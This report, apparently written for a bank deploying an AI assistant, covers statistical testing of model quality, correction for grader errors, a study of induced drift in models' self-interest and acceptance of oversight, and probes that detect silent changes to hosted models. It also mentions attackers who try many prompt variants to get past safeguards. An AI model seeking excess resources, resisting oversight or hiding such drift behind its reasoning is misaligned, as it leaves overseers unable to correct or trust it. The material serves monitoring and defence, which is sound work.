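Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers about fees are wrong, and the bank wants to know if that rate rises to 4%. The bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the *significance level*) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it happens (the *power*).

A difference counts as significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to exceed that limit, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is *p*(1 − *p*), so the number of trials needed in each period is:

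*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, the bank needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or roughly 1,140 independent trials in each period. With 500 trials in each, it would miss a doubling of its error rate slightly more than half the time, and it could reliably detect only a rise to about 5.3% or more. For a given amount of variation, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many trials.

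The bank can do better by asking the same questions in both periods and comparing the answers question by question. If it compares only the totals, 480 correct answers in March and 470 in September, the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The individual results might show that 14 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the assistant's accuracy had stayed the same, each of these 18 changes would have been equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur only about 3% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that the assistant got worse on these questions.

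Pairing works because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this variation from the model's own randomness and reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired and grouped comparisons, and warns that one model's results can change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

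Asking each question repeatedly reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, getting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the test includes. If the bank wants to know only whether the assistant changed on its 500 fixed questions, repeated answers are enough. To estimate the error rate among all customers, it also needs more questions.

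### Forty measures at once

The bank will want separate results for fees, refunds, disclosures and so on. If it tests 40 measures at the 5% level and none has changed, it should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms. If the measures are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Two significant results out of 40 are therefore very weak evidence that the model has changed.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of measures. With 40 measures, each change must be significant at 0.05/40, or 0.125%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. But this makes real changes harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, for example, takes about 2,400 trials in each period instead of about 1,140.

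Alternatively, the bank can retest only the measures that raised an alarm, using new trials. If it requires significance both times, it should expect 0.1 false alarms instead of two. It will also miss more real changes, because a change that each test has an 80% chance of detecting would be detected by both only 64% of the time. Making the second test larger would reduce this loss. The bank should not apply any of this to a confirmed disclosure of a customer's data, which is a failure even if it happens only once.

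### Errors by the grader

The calculations so far assume that the bank knows which answers were wrong. If a model grades the answers, that model can make more mistakes than the assistant did. For example, if 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, a grader that catches 90% of bad answers and clears 98% of good ones will miss 10 bad answers and wrongly flag 198 good ones.

| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
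|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The grader measures a failure rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and 198 of its 288 flags (69%) are wrong. So many flags are wrong because good answers are much more common than bad ones.

If the bank knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. Let *s* be the share of bad answers the grader catches (its *sensitivity*), *c* the share of good answers it clears (its *specificity*), and *f* the true failure rate. The reported rate *R* is then *sf* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives:

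*f* = (*R* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%, the true rate. The formula dates from 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count correct answers, while the bank counts failures, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their version.

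The bank can only estimate *s* and *c* from answers that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the bank's staff had labelled 100 bad answers and 300 good ones, and the grader had performed as above, the interval would run from zero to about 2.6%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 good answers, among which the grader made six mistakes. Running the grader on another 10,000 answers would barely narrow the interval. When failures are rare, the bank should put most of its labelling effort into good answers.

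It can also have people read all 288 flagged answers to remove the false flags. They would confirm 90 failures. Dividing 90 by the grader's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 failures, or 1% of answers, with an interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. This estimate still depends on the grader catching today's failures as often as it caught the labelled ones. If the assistant starts to fail in a new way, the grader may miss far more than 10% of failures.

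The error rates in this example are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The specificity is based on only three mistakes in 94 pairs, and the study used it to correct results for 65,704 pairs.

Comparing two models takes more care because the grader's error rates may differ between them. Suppose the bank's vendor releases a model that writes longer answers, and the grader now wrongly flags 3% of good answers instead of 2%. The true failure rate is still 1%, but the grader flags 3.87% of all answers. If the bank corrects this figure with the old error rates, it gets 2.1% and concludes that failures have doubled.

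Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler measures a grader's quality with *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and is also the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses has a *J* of 0. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A correction that used the same grader error rates for both models confidently put the worse model ahead. So after a model change, the bank should have people label a new sample of answers before it trusts any shift in the corrected rate.

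### When no difference is not enough

If a test finds no significant difference, either nothing changed or the test was too small to show the change. Suppose the bank finds ten wrong answers in 500 in March and ten in a separate sample of 500 in September. Both rates are 2%, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +1.5 percentage points, so the true error rate could have risen from 2% to almost 3.5%.

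To show that performance is stable, the bank needs an *equivalence test*. It first decides the largest change it would accept, for example one percentage point in either direction. After testing the model, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −1 and +1 points, the bank can conclude that any change is smaller than its limit. It uses a 90% interval because it is testing two claims, that the rate has not risen too far and has not fallen too far, each at the 5% level. The result in the example is inconclusive because the interval extends beyond one point.

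Showing stability usually takes more trials than detecting a large change. If the true error rate stays at 2%, the bank needs about 3,360 independent trials in each period for an 80% chance of passing this test. If it cares only whether errors have increased, it can drop the lower limit, and about 2,420 trials per period are enough. The bank has to set the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it could always choose one that the assistant passes.

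### Control charts for repeated tests

A bank that tests every week and compares each result with March's at the 5% level would expect between two and three false alarms a year, even from a single measure. A *control chart*, which factories have long used to decide when a machine needs attention, suits this situation better. The bank plots each week's failures against a normal level and acts when the count goes beyond a limit, usually three standard deviations from normal.

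With 500 new trials a week and a normal failure rate of 2%, the bank expects ten failures, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Three standard deviations above ten is 19.4, so the chart raises an alarm at 20. An unchanged assistant would reach 20 failures in about one week out of 320, or roughly once every six years. If the failure rate doubled to 4%, the chance of an alarm each week would be slightly above 50%, and the bank would wait about two weeks for one on average.

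The chart takes much longer to detect a small rise, and would average about two months at a failure rate of 3%. A *cumulative sum chart* detects such rises sooner because it adds up small excesses. Each week the bank subtracts, say, 12 from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. The total tends to fall back towards zero at the normal rate of ten failures a week, but at 15 it grows by about three a week until it reaches the alarm limit. The bank can choose that limit by simulating several years of results at the normal failure rate and checking how often they raise an alarm.

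These limits assume new, independent trials every week. If the bank reruns one fixed set, the assistant will tend to fail the same hard questions each time, and the count will vary less than the formula predicts. Changes in server load or hardware can make it vary more. It is therefore better to set the limits from a few dozen actual runs of an unchanged assistant. A separate method checks for changes in the served model itself by running a permutation test on token probabilities.

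### An instrument that measures its own error

Jerry Kaplan of Stanford applies many of these methods in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026. He uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or accepts human oversight. He tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot.

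Kaplan created drift on purpose so that he would know its strength. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then measured self-interest, acceptance of oversight, and responses to harmful requests. For self-interest, he wrote 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task required, each in six wordings. He did the same for acceptance of oversight. The 35 harmful requests came from a public benchmark. A separate model classified the answers. Kaplan compared each model with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice, and grouped the six wordings of each question in the statistics. In some comparisons, the correlation between wordings multiplied the variance by as much as three.

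Every version of the models answered every question twice so that ordinary variation could be measured. Across 40 versions, the two sets of self-interest results typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40, which is the number of false alarms expected at the 5% level. The classifier that graded the answers accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, and randomness in the models' answers accounted for most of the rest, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better classifier.

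With reasoning on, the smallest change the instrument could reliably detect in Qwen's self-interest was about three points. With reasoning off, and for Llama, the smallest was 6.5 to 11 points, because answers varied more. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The bank could calculate this minimum for its own tests by multiplying the standard error of a comparison by 2.8, and print it next to each result.

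Kaplan's results also show that a single overall score can hide a change in one disposition. In a first run on seven dispositions, fine-tuning on harmful advice had no detectable effect on the overall score, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then retested self-interest with new questions and found a 12-point fall. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher retests the measure that moved most, which is another reason to check an alarm with new cases.

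The most important result for a firm buying a reasoning model concerns the reasoning setting. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable self-interest answers compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
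| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged, and the 90% confidence interval ruled out a change of more than three points. With reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. In a separate experiment with the same share of harmful answers, at most 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop from 21 points to five.

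Kaplan does not know why this happens. One possibility is that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. He found little sign that the model planned a bad answer and then wrote a good one. Misaligned reasoning came before an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies.

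Kaplan tested only two small models and deliberately induced the drift, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a vendor's updates to a much larger model. He ran most of the training mixtures only once. He argues that a grader's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, but Fiedler's biology example shows that they may not. Giving the same model the test twice cannot reveal this problem, because it never compares two different styles of answer.

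Even so, one clear example is enough to show that a result with reasoning on may not hold with reasoning off. The bank's tests have to use the settings that customers get, including the reasoning level, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Kaplan's fine-tuned versions of Qwen often ran out of tokens before they answered. He discarded those attempts and asked again, and a later experiment suggests that this hid some of the drift. The bank should count answers that stop halfway as failures, because they are bad results for customers.

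Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models both ways. The bank should test the production setting first, then any other setting that customers might get. If the app lowers the reasoning level at busy times to keep responses fast, the bank needs separate results for that level.

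## Detecting changes to the served model between test runs

A full round of tests costs money and takes staff time, so the bank might run one every week or every month, and the served model can change in between. The bank therefore also needs a *probe*, a short fixed request that its software sends every hour to check whether the service still responds as it did before. A probe does not measure quality, so if its results shift, the bank runs the full tests to find out whether the assistant has got worse.

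### Names, identifiers and changelogs

The bank should log the model name it asked for, the model name in the response, and any configuration identifier the host returns for every request from the first day. This provides some evidence of a change at no extra cost. Facchini could not confirm which model gave the 2025 answers in the startup study because the software had not saved the returned name.

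The returned model name reveals a redirect only if the host reports it, and Google's responses did not when the company moved `gemini-3.7-flash` to a newer model. Hosts also decide for themselves what counts as the same model. Together AI automatically redirects requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a newer Mistral model with twice as many parameters, which it lists as the same lineage. It rules out automatic redirects to releases that behave very differently, because it considers silent redirects misleading in those cases. A firm that had tuned its prompts to the smaller Mistral model might think that rule should apply here too. In January 2026, another host, mittwald, began redirecting requds for a Qwen coding model, which Alibaba trains, to a model from a different company, Mistral, according to a note by the developer martin-helmich.

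A configuration identifier can reveal changes to a served model even when its name stays the same. Microsoft tells Azure OpenAI developers to watch a response field called `system_fingerprint` for changes in the backend. According to the *fingerprint* page for vLLM, an open-source serving program, its identifier by default combines the software version, how the server splits the model across chips, and eight characters of a hash of the configuration. The hash covers the model's identity and quantization, among other settings.

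A new identifier is good evidence that the host changed something, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because whoever runs a vLLM server can replace the identifier with fixed text or leave it out. vLLM also builds the identifier from the server's configuration at startup, so adding a safety filter that runs in a separate program probably wouldn't change it.

Changelogs cover only what the vendor knows about and decides to publish. Anthropic's release notes for 27 August 2026 describe new versions of its programming libraries, which the bank's engineers need to know about but which do not affect the assistant's answers (Anthropic, 2026). A vendor cannot announce a fault it has not noticed. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton wrote that the model file never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that the company saw no place where drift could happen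 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sixteen months later, Anthropic's router began sending requests to servers with the wrong configuration.

### Tracking token probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that needs nothing from the vendor except a common API option, which returns the natural logarithms of the highest probabilities that the model computes for the next token. OpenAI's *ChatCompletions* reference, for example, includes a log probability in the record for each token. A token with a probability of 55% has a log probability of −0.60, and less likely tokens have lower values.

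Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, so they tend to shift these numbers even for a prompt that has nothing to do with the change. The shift can be far too small to make the model choose a different word. The difficulty is that the numbers also move when nobody has changed anything, because of the rounding effects described in the previous section. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same letter for two weeks, each log probability fluctuated around its average. Their method therefore compares averages:

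1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the host).
2. Repeat this until there are, say, ten responses from each of two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
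5. For each token, take the difference between the two averages, ignoring the sign, and then average these differences over all the tokens.

In symbols, if *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the averages for token *i* in the two periods and *n* is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is:

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|) / *n*

Suppose the bank collects ten responses on Monday and ten on Tuesday, and the same three tokens appear in all of them.

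| Token | Monday average | Tuesday average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.60 (55%) | −0.69 (50%) | 0.09 |
| "It" | −1.30 (27%) | −1.15 (32%) | 0.15 |
| "X" | −2.50 (8%) | −2.56 (8%) | 0.06 |

The differences add up to 0.30, so *S* is 0.10. A *permutation test* on the same 20 responses can show whether that is large compared with the service's normal variation. A program splits the responses at random into two groups of ten and calculates *S* for those groups, repeating this 10,000 times. If the day made no difference, the Monday and Tuesday groups are like any other random split, and many of the 10,000 splits should have an *S* at least as large. If only 20 of them reach 0.10, the p-value is 0.002, and the bank has good evidence of a change. On a noisier service, 3,000 might reach it, and the same *S* would not be evidence of a change.

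### How well it works in the laboratory

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The changes ranged from tiny to drastic. They compared the method with two others, one that measures changes in accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and one that compares the text of responses to 25 prompts.

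They measured success with AUC, which Target also used to judge its graders. Here, AUC is the probability that *S*, or the other methods' equivalent, is higher when a program compares an altered model with the original than when it compares the original with itself.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
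| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing text | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt every hour. At that rate, the log-probability method takes ten hours to collect ten responses. Collecting all ten every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

Such savings matter most to researchers who watch hundreds of services. The bank watches one and could easily afford $332. The intervals for the first two methods also overlap, so the overall AUC is not a strong reason to prefer log probabilities either. Log probabilities have their clearest advantage in detecting small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, the text comparison detected the change reliably (an AUC of at least 0.9) only after half the weights were gone, the algebra questions after about one in 16, and log probabilities after about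 one in 1,000. Log probabilities also revealed a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. In one small model, a step of LoRA changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The AUC may be lower on a commercial service, which may spread requests over several types of chip. The experiment ran on one type, though it mixed the probes with other users' requests to imitate normal variation.

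### What it found on live services

The same researchers then sent the probe every hour for more than four months to 189 *endpoints* (each one model at one host). At a 5% significance level, 8,760 hourly tests a year would produce about 438 false alarms on each endpoint. The researchers instead compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule excludes the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

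They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because hosts of open models ran about 80% of the endpoints. Those hosts also had a higher rate of suspected changes, about 1.1 per endpoint per year compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a host depends on how that host serves it, even though anyone can download the weights.

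The 19 OpenAI endpoints produced no alarms in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three from the previous section, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year. Smaller changes could also have gone undetected, and OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the companies about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes it unlikely that many of the alarms were ordinary variation, but the study cannot show how many were, or how many real changes it missed.

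The method also requires an API that returns log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered the researchers' requests on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also add restrictions later. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require an output limit of at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although not on its own API. The bank could accept the longer response and use only its first token, and the test would still cost less than $2 a year.

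### Detecting changes from the tokens alone

If the bank's service does not return log probabilities, the bank can use B3IT, a method that looks only at the tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It depends on finding *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the response. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but with a near tie, tiny rounding differences can change the first token from one request to the next. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the first token is the same every time.

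The bank would find its border inputs by trial and error. Its software would send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token. Once it had five, it would send each of them 50 times to record how often each first token normally appears. In every later check, it would send each of the five prompts three times, for a total of 15 requests.

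To compare a check with the record, the software adds up the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares and halves the sum. The result, the *total variation distance*, runs from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the old and new responses have no token in common. Suppose each of the five prompts originally produced "Yes" and "No" 25 times each. If the model has not changed, three new responses to a prompt will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would produce unanimous responses by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. The average distance is about 0.25 for an unchanged model, because three responses cannot split evenly, and 0.5 if the model now gives only one answer to each prompt.

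In the laboratory, this method achieved an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also uses only tokens achieved 0.61 at a similar price and 0.88 at $67. The method was slightly less accurate than tracking log probabilities. Its AUC was 0.87 for models after a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% with more prompts and some extra work for reasoning models. They had excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so these figures are weak evidence about the most expensive models. An earlier search found about 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API and none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests, so the bank has to search on the exact service it uses. The method also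 failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token.

The researchers had already checked 53 endpoints from the earlier search once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 and then above it, for at least four days each, so confirming a change takes several days. Eight endpoints met this rule. One change matched Together AI's redirection of Mistral 7B, which the company's changelog dates to 29 January 2026. The researchers suspect that two others were similar replacements of a DeepSeek model at other hosts, but their only evidence is that Together AI had announced such a replacement a few days earlier.

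Border inputs are specific to a model, so after a real change the bank would have to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. Its system, Stability Monitor, collects 800 short responses in each round and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It uses a permutation test to compare the new lists with an original set, and adds up the evidence over successive rounds.

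In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization in the first round after each change. It needed 18 hourly rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Comparing each round with a fixed starting point helps catch slow changes, which a comparison with only the previous day could miss. The bank can do the same with log probabilities by keeping its first week of responses as a second baseline.

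### What the bank can conclude from an alarm

An alarm shows that the service's output has shifted, but not why or whether customers will notice. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The method had detected a real change, but the alarm didn't show that anyone's answers had got worse. One of the 37 alarms in the log-probability study probably mattered even less. The names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens.

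The size of the shift does not reliably indicate how harmful it is. New chips might move every probability a little without changing any answers about fees. Fine-tuning that makes the model more likely to promise refunds might barely affect its response to the letter "x". The bank therefore has to run its own tests after any alarm, even a small one, to tell whether anything is wrong.

Running the full tests after every alarm is practical only if alarms are fairly rare. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi K2 at several hosts. Nearly every round of monitoring set off an alarm at DeepInfra, while none did at the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot. Rounds typically take place every few hours, so a bank using DeepInfra would have had to run its full tests several times a day. It would have done better to raise the alarm threshold, even though it would then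 miss smaller changes, and rely more on scheduled tests.

### What a quiet probe can miss

A probe that sends the letter "x" would probably have missed the new safety filter that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, because the prompt contains nothing for the filter to block. The probe also doesn't search the bank's documents or call the refund tool. Because it records only the first token, it can miss a setting that makes long answers stop sooner. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare.

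To cover some of these gaps, the bank can send a few fixed messages a day through the whole application. One could describe a stolen card in words the filter should only just allow, and another could ask for a refund that should lead to one particular tool call on a simulated account. These messages are too few to measure an error rate, but they would show if the filter had started blocking all such descriptions or the tool had stopped working.

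Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If each hourly probe had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, the chance that at least one of a day's 24 probes would reach one is only about 18%. A single odd response would hardly change the average, so the bank would be more likely to find such a fault by monitoring live conversations.

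Finally, a provider could recognise the probes and treat them differently. It could keep serving the old model to anyone who sends a lone "x", or store the old response and return it each time. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky for the provider, because being discovered might damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A large vendor seems less likely to evade the probes deliberately than to return a saved response from an ordinary cache, but either would hide a change to the model.

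The bank can easily make both less likely. Longer prompts worked about as well as "x" in the laboratory, so the bank can write a few dozen ordinary-looking ones, keep them private and rotate them. Each prompt needs its own baseline. The bank should also send the probes from the same account and to the same region and deployment as its customers' requests. Otherwise, it could be monitoring a different service from the one its customers use.

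## How private-cloud hosting changes the problem

A bank worried about sending account details to another company will probably consider *private-cloud hosting*, which means running the model in an environment that a host reserves for the bank or that the bank controls itself. People use the term for arrangements as different as a private connection to a widely shared service and a copy of the model's weights on the bank's own machines. All of them protect customers' data to some extent, but only some prevent unannounced changes to the model.

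A private connection, for example, does not prevent such changes. With PrivateLink, which AWS offers for Amazon Bedrock, the bank's software can reach the service without crossing the public internet, so outsiders have fewer chances to intercept a customer's transactions. But AWS still runs the servers that receive the request and loads the weights, serving software and filters they use. If AWS changed any of these, the bank would receive the changed answers over the same private connection. The connection also doesn't prove which model produced the answers.

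### Six questions for each arrangement

The bank should ask the same six questions about each of the four hosting arrangements. The table gives the usual answers in 2026.

| Question | Vendor's own API | Cloud's managed endpoint | Reserved capacity | Weights run by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the weights? | Vendor | Cloud platform, with models the vendor supplies | As for a managed endpoint, but the firm may choose the date | Firm |
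| Who can change the serving software and filters? | Vendor | Cloud platform, sometimes the vendor | As for a managed endpoint | Firm |
| Who can see prompts and answers? | Vendor, within its retention terms | Cloud platform, sometimes the vendor | As for a managed endpoint | Firm |
| Who looks for misuse? | Vendor | Cloud platform, sometimes the vendor | As for a managed endpoint | Firm |
| Who installs fixes? | Vendor | Cloud platform, sometimes the vendor | As for a managed endpoint, but the firm may have to start the upgrade | Firm, if a fix exists |
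| What evidence can the firm collect? | Its own record of requests and answers | Also the cloud's logs | As for a managed endpoint | Also file hashes and full server logs |

On a managed endpoint, who operates the model and who processes the data can differ between two models on the same cloud. Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for using AI models, offers both OpenAI's models and Claude. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models itself and stated in May 2026 that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic operates Claude and processes the data even when the model runs on Azure's machines. Another version runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

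InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's staff even in the Azure-hosted version of Claude. It also quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how the arrangement handles data. A Reddit post is weak evidence of what one bank does, but the concern is reasonable. If a firm approved "AI models on Azure" after reading only the terms for OpenAI's models, Claude comes with different terms from the ones it reviewed.

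Google Cloud also has different retention rules for different models. Google may log prompts to its own models to look for abuse, and customers must take several steps to get zero retention, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for other companies' models and open models. Claude Fable 5 is an exception because Anthropic requires Google Cloud customers to accept retention of up to 30 days.

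The clouds' logs are useful, but the bank has to know what each one records. On Bedrock, the bank can turn on invocation logging, which saves the full request and response for every call. AWS says that neither it nor the vendor can see these logs. Google's audit logs record who did what, where and when, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. On Azure, a customer that has permission to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can confirm the change by checking that the `ContentLogging` property is "false". This is good evidence about data storage, but none of these logs shows whether the host has changed the model's weights.

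A model can also run in the bank's own building without the bank controlling it. Google sells Gemini for customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, but Gemini remains a closed model, so the bank cannot inspect it as it could an open-weight one. Before buying such a product, the bank should ask who installs updates and whether it can refuse them. Cohere and Mistral license some of their commercial models for firms to run on their own machines, so the bank has the model's files and can check them directly.

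### New retention rules for the most capable models

The answers to the six questions can change quickly. On 3 June 2026, AWS described its misuse checks on Bedrock as fully automatic. No person reviewed prompts or answers, and vendors received at most some statistics from the classifiers. Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. To use it on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. The security firm Securosis complained that AWS, the broker between customers and vendors, was now "a passthrough".

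AWS later stopped sharing the data. As of 23 November 2026, it applies the terms described in the first section to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so the data stays with AWS. The setting that permitted sharing still exists but no longer causes data to be shared. A bank that had rejected Bedrock in June because of the sharing could therefore reconsider it in November. A bank that had approved Bedrock in May needed to read the terms again.

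Anthropic applies a similar rule on every cloud. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires retention for "at least 30 days", whereas AWS promises "up to 30 days". The bank has to tell its customers how long other companies keep their data, so it should ask which retention period applies to its account.

A privacy setting can also stop the assistant from working. Bedrock rejects requests to these Claude models if the customer's retention setting does not permit human review, and each region has its own setting. Suppose the bank permits review in its main region but forgets to do so in the backup region. If the main region fails, the assistant switches to the backup and gets an error for every request. The bank can find this mistake beforehand by sending a few test conversations through the backup region.

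Vendors are now trying to detect misuse without keeping customers' data themselves. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the content can stay on servers the customer controls, and that OpenAI will learn only the type and severity of a problem while the customer receives the full alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

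Anthropic has since announced its own system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automatic monitoring of data that customers can keep in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Warnings go directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not need to review anything. Until the system is ready, some customers can use the Fable models without data retention. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS.

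Both systems leave the customer to investigate alerts. If the bank adopts either one, it will need staff available on nights and weekends who can tell an attack from an honest user behaving unusually.

### What the bank loses when the vendor cannot look

Some attacks are visible only to someone who can see many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose someone steals the logins of 50 of the bank's customers and sends four versions from each account. Each account has only four strange messages, but the attacker has made 200 attempts. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, showed how much that many attempts can help an attacker.

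The bank could find this attack itself, because it can see all 50 accounts. But only the vendor might see that the same person had tried the method on three other banks the week before. The vendor can also notice unusual requests sent with a firm's stolen credentials, which Anthropic says are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Microsoft warns customers that detection may be less accurate if they opt out of human review.

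Anthropic's new system, however, looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. It is unlikely to detect that a customer has persuaded the assistant to refund the same £12 charge twice. The bank's fraud staff know its refund rules and customers, so they are better placed to find such cases whether or not the vendor is also monitoring.

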